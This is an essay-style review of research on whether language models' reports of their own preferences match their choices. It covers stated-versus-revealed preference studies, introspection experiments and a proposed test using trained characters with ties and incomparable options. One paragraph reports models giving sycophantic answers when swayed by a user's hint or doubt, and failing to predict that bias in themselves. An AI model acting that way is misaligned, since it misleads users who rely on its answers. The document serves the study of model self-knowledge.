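Gu and colleagues tried to measure the gap between what models endorse and what they choose. They wrote 23 general questions, such as whether it is acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five, with ten paraphrases of each. They also put the models in concrete scenarios where each option matched one of the two possible answers to a question. They measured deviation as the difference between how often a model endorsed a principle and how often it chose accordingly. If it endorsed a principle 90 per cent of the time but followed it 50 per cent, the deviation would be 0.40.

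The average deviation was 0.371 for GPT-4.1 and 0.355 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Deviations on individual questions ranged from 0 on one about fairness to the maximum of 1 on one about risk. The researchers also tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet but had to leave it out of the comparison because it gave neutral answers to 84 per cent of the general questions, even when told to pick one, although it did choose in the concrete scenarios.

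These figures probably overstate the conflict. One can consistently believe that people generally put looks before money but that Kate is an exception, or approve of sacrificing one person for five but hesitate to sacrifice two. Wang and colleagues also object that the scenarios are hypothetical, so the experiment compares two kinds of statement. In their own experiment, models had to do the tasks they picked.

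Tagliabue and Dung first asked Claude models what they would like to talk about, using three wordings of the question 100 times each. They then built a virtual environment with four rooms of 20 letters each. One room's letters matched the interests the model had stated, and the others held coding problems, repetitive tasks or criticism of the model. After a tour of all the rooms, the model could move freely and choose what to read. They randomised which theme was in which room, and later added costs and rewards.

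They report reliable correlations between stated preferences and behaviour, though the correlations were stronger for some models and conditions than others. They take this as evidence that both methods measure the same thing, since independent measures seldom agree by chance. But these two may not be independent. A model trained to play a curious assistant will probably both claim an interest in philosophy and read letters about it. The design also tests whether a model favours its stated interests over criticism or repetitive work, which is a much coarser test than whether it is indifferent between two of those interests.

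Tagliabue and Dung acknowledge that failure to find a correlation would be hard to interpret, because it could mean either that a model has no stable preferences or that it has them and can't report them. They also found that the models' answers to a questionnaire about their well-being changed with the wording, even when the meaning stayed the same.

### When the report can be "equal"

Most comparisons of a model's reports with its choices force the model to state a preference, so they can't show whether the ties it reports match ties in its choices. Mahajan and colleagues allowed "Equal Preference" and "Depends" as answers. They also compared each model's stated ranking of 16 values with the ranking implied by its decisions in 3,000 dilemmas.

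When a model could abstain in its statements but had to choose in the dilemmas, the two rankings usually matched better. For Llama 3.1 405B, the correlation rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7. The rankings also tended to match more closely for more capable models. But when models could also abstain in the dilemmas, the correlation fell to about zero or below for many of them, because so few definite choices remained. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) cites a similar result from Rozen and colleagues, who found that the apparent consistency of a model's values depends strongly on how researchers elicit them.

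The rise from 0.2 to 0.7 suggests that a model's stated preferences predict its choices better when it is allowed to state none. But the rankings leave out the neutral answers, so the result doesn't show whether those answers were correct. To find out, an observer would have to return to the pairs that a model called equal and check whether its choices there depend on the options' positions, split evenly or reverse for a small bonus. The observer should also ask about the same options that the model chooses between, because a model could rank truthfulness above privacy in the abstract and still keep a secret in a particular dilemma.

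Mahajan and colleagues also put a model's stated ranking into its instructions before it faced the dilemmas. This rarely brought its choices closer to the ranking, and it consistently moved the Claude models' choices further away. *The Quine Test* (2026) reports a similar result. Models wrote descriptions of themselves, and other models read these and answered 110 forced-choice questions about preferences. The descriptions mostly failed to make the readers choose like the writers, and succeeded only if they listed the writer's preferences or set them out as a policy.

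The failure may lie in the reader, since even an honest self-description doesn't necessarily let someone else predict its author's specific choices. But in *The Quine Test*, reading its own description also changed a model's choices, which is a good reason to collect reports and choices in separate conversations.

### Does a model know more about itself than others do?

Reports would be much more valuable if a model had what philosophers call privileged access to its own preferences, meaning information about them that nobody else could get from its behaviour. In *Towards Evaluating AI Systems for Moral Status Using Self-Reports* (2023), Perez and Long considered existing models' reports worthless as evidence of inner states, because they mostly imitate human writing or reflect human feedback. To develop privileged access, they proposed training models on questions about themselves with known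 answers, such as how likely they are to solve a problem. The habit of answering accurately might then carry over to questions with unknown answers, including questions about desires. Perez and Long also wanted to check whether reports stay consistent across contexts and whether plausible internal states help to cause them.

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, ran an early test of privileged access on models that are now old. They trained Llama 3.1 70B to predict features of its own answers, such as the second letter of a word it would produce or whether it would pick the more wealth-seeking option, and then trained GPT-4o on the same facts about Llama. GPT-4o was the more capable model, so it should have predicted Llama at least as well if those facts were all that the predictions depended on.

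| | Llama's behaviour | GPT-4o's behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Llama's predictions | 48.5% correct | 36.6% correct |
| GPT-4o's predictions | 31.8% correct | 49.4% correct |

Each model predicted its own behaviour better than the other model did. GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting Llama levelled off at about 35 per cent, so more training data didn't close the gap. Binder and colleagues also changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on another model's answers, without telling it about the change. Its predictions matched its new behaviour 35.4 per cent of the time and its old behaviour 21.7 per cent.

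They suggest that a model may run through its answer internally and then report the feature it was asked to predict. This would explain why the models failed to predict features of long outputs, such as the mood of a film review. It would also limit what an observer can learn about preferences from a model's predictions. A model can state a choice between the library and the park in one word, but many current models reason at length first and may not be able to run through all that reasoning internally.

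The models had no advantage in predicting their own sycophancy. Llama predicted whether a user's hint or doubt would sway its answer with 74.5 per cent accuracy, and GPT-4o predicted this about Llama with 76.5 per cent accuracy. So a model may be no better than an outsider at detecting the bias that most threatens the accuracy of its reports.

Later work questions whether the experiment showed privileged access. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) points out that a model may predict itself better than it predicts another because the two models differ. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, describes a more specific version of this challenge. Models are better at predicting models that resemble them, and every model resembles itself most. Researchers who controlled for this similarity found that models had no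 further advantage in predicting themselves.

Lindsey used a different method, concept injection, in which he added the internal pattern for a concept to a model's processing and tested whether the model could detect it. The experimenter therefore directly controls the state that the model has to report. *Strangers to Themselves* reports that more capable models were better at this. However, detecting an implanted concept is quite different from detecting indifference between two charities, and *Agentic Large Language Models* describes the overall evidence for privileged access as mixed.

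### Training in preferences and asking about them

Nobody knows a model's ordinary preferences in advance, so Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, trained preferences into GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. They invented 100 choosers with random tastes. One, called Macbeth, chose only between condos, which differed in five features, including ceiling height and size. They drew a random weight between −100 and 100 for each feature, so Macbeth was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones. The training data included 50 of each chooser's choices but not the weights.

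The researchers then asked the models to make new choices for each character and estimated the weights the models were using. These estimates correlated with the intended weights at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o mini. In separate conversations, the researchers asked the models how heavily they were weighting each feature.

| Correlation between reported weights and weights in use | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
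|---|---|---|
| Models not trained on the choices | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Models trained on the choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Models also trained to report other characters' weights | 0.74 | 0.75 |

Common sense can't explain these results, since the weights were random and the untrained models failed to guess them. Nor could the models have inferred the weights from their own recent choices, because those were in other conversations. Training on reports also raised GPT-4o's correlation from 0.46 to 0.71 for characters whose tastes the researchers had never trained into it. The highest correlation that Plunkett and colleagues know of for people is about 0.80.

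A model may report its weights fairly accurately and still miss a tie. Suppose a model choosing between flats gives light a weight of 60 and quiet a weight of 40. A flat with two more units of light then ties with one that has three more units of quiet, since both add 120 points. If the model reports 65 for light and 40 for quiet, its reported weights imply a preference for the brighter flat. An observer who wants to find ties should therefore ask the model directly how it compares the two flats.

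Plunkett and colleagues leave open how the models produced their reports. Training on Macbeth's choices may also have stored a fact such as "Macbeth likes low ceilings", which a model could later retrieve without examining how it decides. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, stress the difference between this kind of retrieval and introspection. An accurate stored fact would be enough to check a ranking, but it might become outdated if later training changed the choices.

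There was also no outside model with the same information. Anyone who saw Macbeth's 50 choices could estimate his weights statistically, and might do so more accurately than the trained model. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) uses a closely related design without any training on reports. It compares the preferences researchers intended a model to have, those its choices reveal and those it reports. Both designs score every option with a weighted sum, so two options could tie by coincidence but could not be incomparable.

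### A test with ties and gaps

A more decisive experiment would train a model to follow a ranking whose ties and gaps the experimenter already knows. The experimenter could invent two flat hunters, Clara and Dora, who both toss a coin when they have no preference. Clara adds up the scores for quiet and light and prefers the higher total. Dora follows the original flat hunter's rule and has no way of weighing quiet against light.

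| Flats (quiet, light) | Clara | Dora |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) or (1, 3) | Equal, tosses a coin | Can't compare, tosses a coin |
| (3, 2) or (1, 3) | Takes (3, 2) | Can't compare, tosses a coin |
| (3, 2) or (3, 1) | Takes (3, 2) | Takes (3, 2) |

The experimenter would train a model on many of Clara's and Dora's choices, without using words such as "equal" or "can't compare". He would then ask it, in new conversations, about pairs it hadn't seen. To do well, the model would have to report that Clara ranks two options equally and that Dora can't compare them, even where the two women had chosen the same way. He would invent many more characters, with different features and rules, so that a few lucky answers couldn't decide the result.

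He would also show the same choices to outside models and ask them the same questions. The outside models should include an untrained copy of the first model, since that is the closest match to it. If they classify the pairs equally well, he could have learned everything in the trained model's reports from the choices alone.

An outside model might work out both women's rules and get every answer right, so the trained model couldn't do better. The most informative pairs are therefore those where training didn't work as intended. Suppose the experimenter meant Clara to have 20 ties among the new pairs, but small bonuses show that the trained model, when choosing for her, slightly favours the quieter flat in five of them. An outside model that has worked out Clara's rule will report 20 ties. If the trained model reports a preference in those five pairs and a tie in the other 15, it has shown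 knowledge of its own dispositions that the training choices didn't contain. For a fair comparison, the experimenter should also show the outside models some of the trained model's other choices, in case these reveal the bias.

Finally, he could train the model on new choices in which Dora has started to trade quiet against light. If, without further training on reports, its reports about her change from "can't compare" to "equal" or to a preference, the model isn't just repeating an old description.

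Parts of this experiment have been done. Plunkett and colleagues trained known preferences into models and kept choices separate from reports. Binder and colleagues compared a model's predictions with an outsider's and then changed the model's behaviour. None of their experiments included known ties and incomparable pairs, and it is unclear whether anyone has run the whole test. Even a successful test would not establish that a model reports its own attitudes accurately, because Clara and Dora are characters. A model may report their ties accurately and still give a trained answer when the observer asks about the model's own attitude to the library and the park.
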